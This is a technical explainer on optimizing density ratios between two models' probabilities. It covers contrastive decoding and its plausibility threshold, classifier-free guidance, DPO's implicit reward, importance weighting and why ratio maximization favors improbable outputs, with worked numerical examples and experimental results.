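# Plausibility constraints on optimizing the ratio of two models' probabilities

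## Density ratios and the ways they are optimized

A density ratio is the probability that one model gives to an output, divided by the probability that another model gives to the same output. Several machine learning methods optimize such ratios to choose the words of a text, make a generated image fit its label, train chatbots on human preferences, or learn from the logs of an older system. An output can have a very high ratio even when both models give it almost no probability, and such outputs are often nonsense. A plausibility constraint guards against this by limiting the optimization to outputs with reasonable probability under a trusted model.

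### Probabilities of tokens and sequences

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

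The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the earlier tokens. If a model gives "New" a probability of 0.2 after some prompt, then gives "York" 0.9, the probability of "New York" is 0.18. Long sequences have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹), so programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

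### The density ratio and the log ratio

Call the two models p and q. The density ratio of an output x is p(x)/q(x), with p as the numerator model and q as the denominator model. Its natural logarithm, log p(x) − log q(x), is the log ratio, which is positive when x is more probable under p. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | p | q | Density ratio | Log ratio |
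|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.700 | 0.5000 | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| located | 0.299 | 0.4999 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| teapot | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10.00 | 2.30 |

"Teapot" has by far the highest ratio, although its probability under p is one in a thousand. The ratio doesn't reflect how large the two probabilities are, so 0.9 divided by 0.09 also gives 10.

The log ratio of a sequence is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so small differences accumulate. A token with a log ratio of 0.1 is about 10% more probable under p than under q. If every token in a 100-token text has that log ratio, the text has a log ratio of 10 and a density ratio of about 22,000.

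### KL and chi-squared divergence

Averaging over all outputs turns the ratio into a measure of how far apart two models are. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average log ratio over samples from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it with a factor of one half, which many textbooks leave out:

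χ²(p‖q) = ½ Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x) − 1]²

With this definition, the average density ratio over samples from p equals 1 + 2χ².

If q gives a common outcome probability 0.99 and a rare one 0.01, and p gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios p/q are 0.909 and 10. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log 0.909 + 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.144. The chi-squared divergence is ½ × (0.99 × 0.0083 + 0.01 × 81), or about 0.409. If the rare outcome's probability under q falls to 0.0001 and p stays the same, the ratio for that outcome rises from 10 to 1,000. KL roughly quadruples, to 0.596, while chi-squared grows about 120-fold, to 49.9.

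KL never exceeds twice the chi-squared divergence, but Huang and colleagues note that no similar bound limits chi-squared in terms of KL. The order of the models also matters. In the original example, KL(q‖p) is 0.071, half of KL(p‖q). Both KL(p‖q) and χ²(p‖q) are infinite if p gives any probability to an output that is impossible under q.

### Four uses of a ratio

In contrastive decoding, the log ratio is a score to maximize. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, generate text by searching for the continuation x with the highest value of

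log expert(x) − log amateur(x)

The expert is a large language model, with 13 billion parameters for example, and the amateur is a small one, with perhaps 125 million. Optimizing the ratio of their probabilities is meant to avoid faults such as repetition, which are more common in small models than in large ones.

Guidance uses the ratio as a direction. Diffusion models, which generate most of today's synthetic images, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step the network estimates the direction in which the image becomes more probable, that is, the gradient of its log-probability. Classifier-free guidance, the method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, combines two such estimates, one made with a label c and one made without it:

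(1 + w) × conditional direction − w × unconditional direction

The purpose is to make each image a clearer example of its label, though this somewhat reduces variety. The formula equals the conditional direction plus w times the difference between the conditional and unconditional directions. That difference is the gradient of log p(x|c) − log p(x). *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) explains that, by Bayes' rule, this is also the gradient of log p(c|x), the log-probability that a classifier would give the label for this image. This holds for exact directions, but Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between two learned estimates is in general not the gradient of any classifier.

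The same arithmetic works on tokens, with (1 + w) log p − w log q as the score. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, trace how separate research communities rediscovered it under names that include context-aware decoding and model diff amplification. They also point out that the original contrastive decoding score is the bare log ratio. The (1 + w) form equals log p plus w times the log ratio, so a token's score also depends on its own probability under p, not just on the ratio. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) extends the scheme by adding two log-probability differences, each with its own weight, to one model's score.

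Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats the log ratio as a reward. Developers often train a chatbot on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Researchers call the model in training the policy. The reference model is the one it should stay close to, usually its own starting point. The older procedure first fits a separate reward model to the pairs, and then uses reinforcement learning to maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The ideal solution of that problem is known. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

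implicit reward(x) = β × [log policy(x) − log reference(x)]

A term in the reward that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels when two answers are compared, so a model can be trained on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) connects this kind of training with contrastive decoding. If the expert is a model after preference training and the amateur is the same model before it, the contrastive score is the implicit reward up to a constant factor.

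Importance weighting uses the ratio as a multiplier. Suppose a website has logs of the articles that its old system recommended and of how readers responded. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, estimate how a new system would have done by averaging, over the logged outputs,

observed reward(x) × new(x)/old(x)

Weighting the logged responses by the density ratio corrects for how often the old system showed each article. If the new system would show an article three times as often as the old one did, each logged response to it counts three times.

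These methods differ in what the optimization changes. Contrastive decoding and guidance keep both models fixed and change the output, while DPO and importance-weighted learning train the numerator model. The trusted model is in the numerator in contrastive decoding (the expert) but in the denominator in DPO (the reference).

### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a method maximizes its score. Engineers can raise it in several ways, including by searching more widely. Greedy decoding takes the best-scoring token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial texts (five in Li and colleagues' work) and extends them all.

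Another is a larger amplification strength w. Sampling one token with the (1 + w) score draws from a distribution proportional to p(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]^w, so w is an exponent on the density ratio. In the three-token example, the probability of "teapot" rises from 0.1% at w = 0 to 0.9% at w = 1, 34% at w = 3, and 96% at w = 5.

In preference training, the corresponding setting is the regularization strength β, where a smaller value means more pressure. If one answer earns 1 more unit of reward than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of that answer by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The notation is easy to confuse because Brzozowski and colleagues use β for the amplification strength, where a larger value means more pressure.

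Optimization pressure can also come from drawing more samples. Best-of-N draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares this method on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, about 8 images from the base model matched one from the trained model. On prompts that specify where objects stand, even 32 were not enough. Extra samples help only to the extent that the base model produces the wanted output often enough for it to appear among them.

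Each gradient step in training adds optimization pressure. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the KL divergence from the starting model rose steadily during reinforcement learning, so researchers often use KL to gauge this pressure. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in a simplified model that if KL is limited to K, true reward can rise by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the spread of rewards among answers. The number of human comparisons behind the score, n, sets a second limit, which grows only in proportion to √(log n). If K is too large for the amount of data, training can cause overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

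KL is an imperfect gauge, however. In the 2022 experiments, best-of-N both improved and overoptimized at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did.

### What "close to the reference" can mean

Most remedies for overoptimization keep the optimized system close to a model that people trust. The word "close" covers at least three different conditions.

The most common constraint is a small average divergence, but an average can be small while single ratios are enormous. Suppose the reference gives some string of gibberish a probability of one in a billion, and the policy gives it one in a thousand. The ratio is a million, yet if all other probabilities are only rescaled, the KL divergence is just 0.013. The chi-squared divergence is about 500. KL is the mean of the log ratio. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the tail of the log ratio through the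 coverage profile, which is the share of samples whose density ratio is at least N. The paper proves that this share is at most KL/log(N/e). For a KL of 0.013 and an N of one million, the limit is 0.1%, almost exactly the share of gibberish in the example.

KL divergence, the average log ratio, can also overstate how much the policy differs from the reference. If the reference gives zero probability to an output that the policy produces once in a thousand samples, KL is infinite, even if the other 999 samples have ratios close to 1. KL can also increase with sequence length. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL divergence from the data grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile did not.

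A stricter condition is to bound the ratio, so that policy(x)/reference(x) is at most some number M for every output x. No kind of output can then become more than M times as frequent as it was under the reference. If the reference produces gibberish once in a million samples and M is 16, the policy produces it at most 16 times in a million. Best-of-N meets this condition with M = N, whatever the score, because an output can win only if it is among the N draws. A bounded ratio also keeps KL at or below log M, which is 2.8 for M = 16.

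Capping the ratio used in an estimate is a weaker constraint than capping the policy's actual ratio. Swaminathan and Joachims replace any importance weight above M with M. Raising the ratio past M then brings no further gain in the estimate, but the cap itself doesn't stop the new policy's actual ratio from exceeding M.

The third condition requires the output to belong to a set of plausible outputs. Li and colleagues allow a token only if its probability under the expert is at least a fraction α of the most probable token's, and they set α to 0.1. In the three-token example the cutoff is 0.07, which excludes "teapot" and keeps "Paris" and "located". The rule doesn't constrain the choice among the allowed tokens, so a decoder may choose the least probable one every time.

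It may also do so at every step of a long text. Suppose that at each of twenty steps the expert gives 0.8 to one token and 0.16 to another, and both pass the threshold. Always choosing the more likely token produces a text with a probability of about 1%, while always choosing the other produces one with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. An output is on-distribution if it has non-negligible probability under the reference model, so being on-distribution depends on the whole output as well as on each token.

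## Why the highest ratios fall on improbable outputs

Li and colleagues motivate their plausibility constraint with an example in which "1961" is a good next token, with a probability of 0.1 under the expert. The token with the highest log ratio is "NetMessage", which has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert, or about one in 330 million, and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 37,500. The paper gives the log ratio as 10.6 (the rounded probabilities give 10.5).

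The same score undervalues obvious tokens. The models' tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log ratio is only 0.0006, well below that of bad continuations.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic and holds for any two models. The rest depends on how language models err on rare tokens and how those errors affect the results of a search.

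### How the denominator limits the ratio

No probability exceeds 1, so p(x)/q(x) can't exceed 1/q(x), and the log ratio can't exceed −log q(x). If the denominator model gives a token a probability of 0.5, its log ratio is at most ln 2, or 0.69, however good the token is. For "orn" the limit is about 0.01, so its score wouldn't be competitive even if the expert gave it a probability of 1. A log ratio of 10.6 is possible only for tokens that the amateur gives less than 1 chance in 40,000. "1961" would reach it only if the amateur gave it a probability of about 2.5 in a million.

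Another limit applies to all high-ratio outputs together. The average density ratio over samples from q is

Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1

Outputs with a ratio of at least t have a combined probability of at most 1/t under q, because a higher probability would push the average ratio above 1, which is impossible. This is a case of Markov's inequality. At a given step, all the tokens that score at least as high as "NetMessage" together have at most 1/37,500 of the amateur's probability. Similarly, texts with a log ratio of 10 or more make up at most one in 22,000 of the texts the denominator model would write.

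### Signal and noise in the tail

Both limits apply only to q. A token with a tiny probability under q may have a high probability under p, the numerator model, or a tiny one there too. The second row of the table below is an invented example of the kind of token that contrastive decoding is meant to find.

| Token | p | q | Highest possible log ratio | Actual log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "orn" after "unic" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
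| A fact that only the expert has learned | 0.3 | 0.000008 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| "NetMessage" | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 30.2 | 10.5 |

The fact and "NetMessage" have the same ratio, so no rule based only on the ratio can distinguish them, even though their probabilities under p differ by a factor of 100 million.

Linguists know this problem from pointwise mutual information, the log of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. In a corpus of 50 million words, two words that each occur 1,000 times, always side by side, score ln 50,000, or 10.8. Two misspellings that each occur once, next to each other, score higher, at ln 50,000,000, or 17.7.

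The measure is still useful. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) used mutual information to choose chatbot replies, because the most probable reply was often a bland "I don't know". Such a reply suits almost any message, so its probability without the message is high and its ratio is low. In this case a low probability without the message was a real sign of a specific reply, and the systems gave more varied and more appropriate answers.

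A token's high ratio can reflect something only the expert has learned, even when the token is a worse answer. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng et al., 2024) gives the example of a question whose clues point to bees. The expert and a tiny amateur both rate "Bees" as the clearest answer, but only the expert also rates alternatives such as "Invertebrates" as plausible. Contrastive decoding then ranks "Invertebrates" first, which is a worse answer because many invertebrates can't fly.

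Chang and colleagues explain this as extrapolation. If each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding reproduces, up to a rescaling, the logits of a much larger hypothetical model. With an expert of 6.9 billion parameters, an amateur of 70 million and an amplification strength of w = 1, the hypothetical model has about 680 billion parameters. At w = 5 it has more than 10¹⁹ parameters, and extrapolating that far from two points is unreliable. The logit of "Invertebrates" rises steeply between the amateur and the expert, so extrapolation puts it above that of "Bees", which was already near the top.

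### How accurate probabilities are in the tail

Both models' probabilities are estimates, so the computed log ratio equals the true one plus the error in log p minus the error in log q. The error in each logarithm depends on the relative error in the probability, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ for a true probability of 10⁻¹² distorts the score by 6.9, as much as an estimate of 0.5 for a true probability of 0.0005.

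Training does little to correct relative errors among rare tokens. A language model learns by reducing its log loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that come next in the training text. If "NetMessage" never follows a certain prompt, cutting its probability there from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ lowers the loss by only 3 × 10⁻⁹. Two models can therefore differ by a factor of 37,500 on such a token with almost no effect on how well either predicts text.

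The softmax function can't output zero, so every model gives some probability to tokens that never occur. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) measured this probability on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so the true probability of every next word was known. Small transformers (the usual type of neural network for language) systematically gave probability to words that could not come next. The fit was worse in contexts with more possible next words. In a simplified model with k equally likely next tokens, the probability given to impossible tokens late in training is roughly proportional to k, and halving it takes twice as much training.

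The same researchers compared two OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, a pair much like an amateur and an expert. Among contexts of similar frequency, the models disagreed more when more continuations were plausible.

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) found a similar pattern for whole sentences. They treated the output of one language model as an artificial language with known probabilities, and trained other models on it. The trained models underestimated the probability of well-formed sentences, most of all the rare ones. They overestimated the probability of corrupted sentences, made by applying up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation but didn't end it. LeBrun and colleagues define a model's error on a sentence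 as the log ratio log p(model) − log p(true), so maximizing that ratio would find the sentence that the model overestimates most.

A model's size strongly affects how much probability it leaks to nonsense. In an experiment with arithmetic strings in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned about 36% of its probability to strings that had never occurred, and one with 86 million assigned them 0.3%. On average, such a difference helps contrastive decoding, because it makes nonsense more probable under the amateur than under the expert. With these two models as amateur and expert, the impossible strings would have an overall expert-to-amateur ratio of 0.003/0.36, less than 1/100. Any nonsense with a high ratio must therefore be an exception to this average.

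Other studies find that language models' probabilities are fairly accurate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tests whether models are calibrated, meaning that tokens with a predicted probability of 70% come next 70% of the time. Recalibrating 45 saved versions of public models improved their log loss by less than 0.34%. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares the predictions of the Pythia family of open models with the next-token frequencies in their training data. In a sample of contexts balanced by length and frequency, the model's distribution was almost identical to the training frequencies for 20% of contexts but far off for many others.

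*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares language models' probabilities with the words people chose to complete sentences. On average, the models gave about 1% probability to words that 1% of people chose, but only about 25% to words that 75% of people chose.

These tests provide little evidence about tokens as rare as "NetMessage". Such tokens barely affect log loss, and a word that 1% of people choose is millions of times more probable than they are. Izzo measures distance as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Raising one token's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ changes this distance by about 0.001, while the contexts that count as almost identical have distances of up to 0.0056. A model could match its training data this closely and still be wrong by a factor of a million on one token.

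Researchers disagree about the cause of the errors. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) attributes some overestimates to the softmax bottleneck. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't adjust them all independently. Izzo tested this by fitting the data directly with 2,560 numbers per context, as many as a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model uses. The fit was far better than any trained model achieved, which suggests that the bottleneck isn't the main cause there. The test covered only about 84,000 contexts, though. In Zucchet and colleagues' small transformers, a longer list improved predictions in ambiguous contexts, so the bottleneck may matter more for small amateurs than for large experts.

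### Differences between models that should agree

When two models ought to be identical, any log ratio between them is noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where developers often run one model in two programs, a fast one that generates text and a more precise one that computes the training updates. The programs round numbers differently, which shifts the logits slightly. If no logit shifts by more than a small amount ε, the log-probability of a token changes by at most about

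2ε × (1 − p)

The limit on the rounding error is 0.02ε for a token with a probability of 0.99 and close to 2ε, about a hundred times as much, for a very rare token. Rounding therefore makes the tail less reliable than the top, but the error never exceeds 2ε, however rare the token is.

Separate training runs produce larger differences. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, trained with the same design but different starting weights and orders of training data. The models came to agree when the next word was common, but for rare words they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start, when their predictions were close to uniform.

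This result concerns words that are rare in the language as a whole. When the researchers instead grouped words by how predictable they were in context, only the highly predictable ones differed from the rest. Disagreement was about the same for words with a probability of one half as for words with a probability of 1 in 256 or less. The evidence is stronger for a gap in reliability between near-certain tokens and the rest than for a steady decline in reliability as probability falls.

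Larger models are more consistent, but the improvement is slow. In the public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, ten times as many parameters reduced the disagreement between comparable models by 24% to 37%. Positions where the next token was hard to predict accounted for a growing share of the remaining disagreement.

### How search selects errors

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a search many errors to choose from. Suppose the errors in the log ratios are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two-thirds of them are then smaller than σ in size. The largest is much bigger, and *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematical paper, gives a standard approximation for its expected value in units of σ:

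√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln n)

Here n is the number of tokens and γ is a constant, about 0.577. For 50,000 tokens, the result is about 4.25. The leading term alone is 4.65, an upper limit that holds even if the errors are correlated, as those of similar words probably are.

Doubling the vocabulary raises the expected maximum error only from 4.25σ to 4.40σ. The size of the individual errors matters much more. The largest error multiplies the density ratio by about 70 if σ is 1 and by about 4,900 if σ is 2. Errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution would produce even larger extremes.

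Nonsense can win even when the amateur usually gives it more probability than the expert does. Suppose nonsense tokens have a log ratio of −5 on average, with a σ of 2. The highest of 50,000 would still be about 3.5. No token with a probability above 3% under the amateur can match that, because the ratio can't exceed 1/q, where q is the amateur's probability. A threshold that left only three candidates, with the same σ, would reduce the expected largest error from 4.25σ to 0.85σ.

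### How errors add up over a text

One "NetMessage" adds as much to a text's log ratio as 100 tokens that are each 11% more probable under the expert. Errors in the log ratio also add up across tokens. If tokens are chosen without regard to their errors, and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, they partly cancel, and their sum over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 10σ. If a decoder takes the token with the largest error at every step, the errors all have the same sign and add up to about 425σ.

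Ordinary sampling also selects errors, though more weakly. A program that overestimates some rare tokens and underestimates others will produce the overestimated ones more often. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* shows that, as a result, when the fast program samples a rare token, it has usually given that token a higher probability than the precise program does. These differences accumulate over a long text, and the ratio between the two copies' probabilities can grow exponentially with length. Such mismatches often make training collapse.

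An improbable token also becomes part of the context for every later prediction. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write up to 1,024 tokens each. The models' uncertainty at each step rose as their own texts grew longer, while their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified theory in which the model eventually generates a token that it saw only once in training, after which its predictions become inaccurate. More training data reduces the error slowly because it always contains new rare items. The theory implies that, for a distribution of words typical of fiction, reducing the error tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. Measured improvement with model size was similarly slow for prose and faster for computer code. The texts in these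 measurements came from plain sampling, which picks very improbable tokens only occasionally. A search for the highest ratio can pick one at every step, and it then compares the two models in a context that neither has learned to continue.

### The Neyman–Pearson objection

Statisticians call the density ratio the likelihood ratio, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that it is the best possible statistic for deciding whether an observation x came from p or from q. For a given rate of false alarms (samples from q that the test attributes to p), no test detects more of the samples from p than one that chooses p whenever p(x)/q(x) is above some threshold. This result does not by itself justify maximizing the ratio.

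The lemma is about identifying the source of an output, though, and an output can be strong evidence of its source without being good. Someone who considered the two models equally likely to have written a token would, on seeing "NetMessage", put the odds at 37,500 to 1 in favor of the expert. Similarly, "Invertebrates" is stronger evidence for the expert than "Bees".

A good test must also attribute more than the highest-ratio outputs to p. In the earlier example with the prompt "The capital of France is", a test that attributes only "teapot" to p has a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and detects only 0.1% of the samples from p, which is the most any test with that rate can detect. To detect 70.1%, the test must also attribute "Paris" to p, which raises the false-alarm rate to 50.01%. The lemma gives the order in which a test should add outputs to the set it attributes to p, but it does not imply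 that the first output added is typical of p, let alone desirable.

The lemma also assumes that p and q are known exactly. Errors in the tail rarely affect a test because its observations come from one of the two models. Even if the computed ratio for "NetMessage" is badly wrong, the token appears in only about three of every billion samples from the expert. A decoder that maximizes the ratio chooses the output itself, so it selects "NetMessage" whenever that token's computed ratio is the highest.

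## The plausibility threshold in contrastive decoding

Li and colleagues keep tokens such as "NetMessage" out of the search with a rule they call the adaptive plausibility constraint. Its one setting, the plausibility threshold α, lies between 0 and 1.

### The algorithm

To choose each token, the program takes these steps:

1. Run the expert on the text so far to get its probability for every token in the vocabulary.
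2. Multiply the highest of these probabilities by α. If the top token has a probability of 0.4 and α is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.04.
3. Give every token below the cutoff a score of minus infinity, so that the search can't choose it. Programmers call this masking.
4. Run the amateur, and score each remaining token by its log ratio, log expert − log amateur.
5. Extend the text with the highest-scoring tokens, and repeat.

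The goal is to find the continuation with the highest total log ratio among those in which every token passes the cutoff. There are too many continuations to compare, so Li and colleagues approximate the best one by using beam search on the summed token scores.

Contrastive decoding also uses a deliberately weakened amateur, which sees only the last token of the prompt while the expert sees the whole prompt. With GPT-2 models, the method also divides the amateur's logits by a temperature of 0.5 before the softmax, which concentrates the amateur's probability on its most likely tokens. Those tokens are often repetitive, so the contrast penalizes repetition more.

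Every token passes at α = 0, while only the expert's top token passes at α = 1, so the method becomes greedy decoding and the amateur has no effect. In between, the number of candidates depends on how confident the expert is. If its top token has probability m, at most 1 + (1/m − 1)/α tokens can pass, because the others share a probability of 1 − m and each needs at least αm. With α = 0.1, the limit is 91 tokens when m is 0.1, 11 when m is 0.5, and one when m is above 10/11 (about 0.91).

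### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a bad token with a high log ratio, such as "NetMessage". The threshold removes "NetMessage" because "1961" has a probability of 0.1 at the same step, so the cutoff is at least 0.01, which is millions of times the probability of "NetMessage".

A false negative is a good token with a low log ratio, such as "orn" after "unic". The expert gives "orn" a probability of 0.99, so no other token can reach the cutoff of 0.099, and "orn" is chosen as the only candidate.

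This second repair relies on the expert's confidence. Li and colleagues argue that a large model is very confident about easy decisions, but spreads its probability over several alternatives where a small model would repeat itself. When that is true, the contrast has no effect on the easy steps and full effect on the others. But the expert may be less confident on an easy step. If it gives the obvious token 0.8 and a rival 0.1, both pass, and the program chooses the rival if its ratio is higher. The expert may also be confident in a bad token, and if it gives that token 0.95, the rule forces the program to choose it.

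### Comparison with top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling

Other decoding methods also discard improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95. Min-p sampling, like contrastive decoding, sets its cutoff at a fraction of the top token's probability, but it then samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities, without using an amateur model.

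The rules differ most when the model is uncertain. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.96 in one context. In another, 20 tokens have a probability of 0.04 each, and 2,000 others share the remaining 0.2 equally.

| Rule | Candidates in the confident context | Candidates in the uncertain context |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nucleus, total 0.95 | 1 | 1,520 |
| Threshold, α = 0.1 | 1 | 20 |

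Ordinary sampling picks each of the 1,500 unlikely tokens in the nucleus about once in 10,000 tries, so they do limited harm. A search for the highest ratio doesn't take their low probability into account, so it needs a rule that excludes them.

### The 2022 ablation

Li and colleagues measured the effect of removing the threshold. The expert was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the amateur was GPT-2 small. The program generated 256 tokens to continue each passage from its first 32 words. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and is the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

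| Measure | α = 0.1 | No threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity | 17.77 | about 200,000 |
| Coherence with the prompt | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Diversity | 0.89 | 1.00 |

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000 on any text. Without the threshold, the output's perplexity was four times as high. The output was nonsense, but its diversity score was perfect because the score measures only how rarely short sequences of tokens repeat, and none did.

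With the threshold, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse, averaged over two expert models and three kinds of text. The models in these tests are old and small, but the failure without a threshold comes from maximizing the ratio alone, so larger models would not prevent it.

### Adding the amplification strength

In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) kept the threshold but scored the remaining tokens by (1 + w) × expert logit − w × amateur logit. As w grows, the ranking approaches that of the log ratio alone. The original method therefore corresponds to infinite w, which helps explain why it depended so heavily on the threshold.

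At a moderate w, the expert's probability gives some protection against implausible tokens. A less probable token scores higher than a more probable one only if its advantage in density ratio, raised to the power w, is greater than its disadvantage in probability. "NetMessage" has a density ratio of 37,500 but is about 33 million times less probable than "1961". It scores higher than a token with a probability of 0.1 and a ratio of 1 only if w is above about 1.6. Consistent with this, O'Brien and Lewis found that α made little difference to their results when w was below 1.

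However, the threshold doesn't prevent the damage caused by setting w too high. The table shows the percentage of grade-school math problems that two LLaMA experts solved when each was paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur.

| w | 7-billion-parameter expert | 65-billion-parameter expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 51.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 44.6 |

At w = 1 the larger expert did worse than with no contrast at all, although every token it wrote had passed the threshold.

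### Extrapolation and "obvious blindness"

Chang and colleagues' extrapolation theory offers an explanation for both the gains and the losses. The (1 + w) score adds w times the difference between the two models' logits to the expert's logit. On a logarithmic scale of model size, it therefore extends the trend beyond the expert by w times the distance between the two models, to a hypothetical model of size

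expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^w

The log ratio alone ranks tokens by how steeply their logits rise with model size, regardless of how high the logits already are, so it does not correspond to a model of any finite size.

The theory accounts for several practical rules. The amateur should come from the same model family as the expert, because otherwise the contrast exaggerates differences in their training data. If Biden appears more often in the amateur's data than in the expert's, the contrast shifts the output toward Trump. A much smaller amateur is usually better, because a trend drawn through two points is more reliable when they are far apart, and because a tiny model gets fewer easy answers right. O'Brien and Lewis found that with a 65-billion-parameter expert, a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur improved math results, while a 7-billion-parameter one made them worse.

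Chang and colleagues use the term "obvious blindness" for cases where contrastive decoding passes over the best answer because the amateur also gives it a high probability, as in the question about flying animals where "Invertebrates" beats "Bees". The threshold often fails to prevent this. Suppose the expert gives "Bees" 0.6 and "Invertebrates" 0.2, and the amateur gives them 0.6 and 0.01. The density ratios are 1 for "Bees" and 20 for "Invertebrates". With α = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.06, so both words pass, and the bare ratio selects "Invertebrates". The (1 + w) score also selects "Invertebrates" for any w above 0.37 (where 20^w > 3).

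An α above one third would exclude "Invertebrates" in this example, but it would also exclude many good alternatives elsewhere. Chang and colleagues regard thresholds as a partial remedy because strict ones make the output too uniform. In an audit for rare behavior, a strict threshold may also remove the tokens the auditor is looking for.

Some of O'Brien and Lewis's results fit this account. Contrastive decoding lowered scores on two tests of factual recall, from 60.0 to 57.8 and from 72.2 to 69.9. In 100 math problems that they checked by hand, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while misunderstandings fell from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20. A small model may also get simple facts and sums right, though these experiments didn't test that explanation and the counts are small. Li and colleagues similarly found that contrasting with a small model gave worse summaries than ordinary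 beam search. In summarization, the amateur's most probable outputs are already good.

Chang and colleagues' remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, fits curves to the probabilities that models of several sizes give each token. Unlike a straight line through logits, such a curve levels off, so a token that already has a high probability can keep it. The researchers train the amateur so that subtracting its logits from the expert's reproduces the curve's predicted end point. On two datasets, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model using this method had lower perplexity than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Generating text takes no more computation than with ordinary contrastive decoding, but training requires outputs from the medium-sized models.

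### How much the threshold contributes by itself

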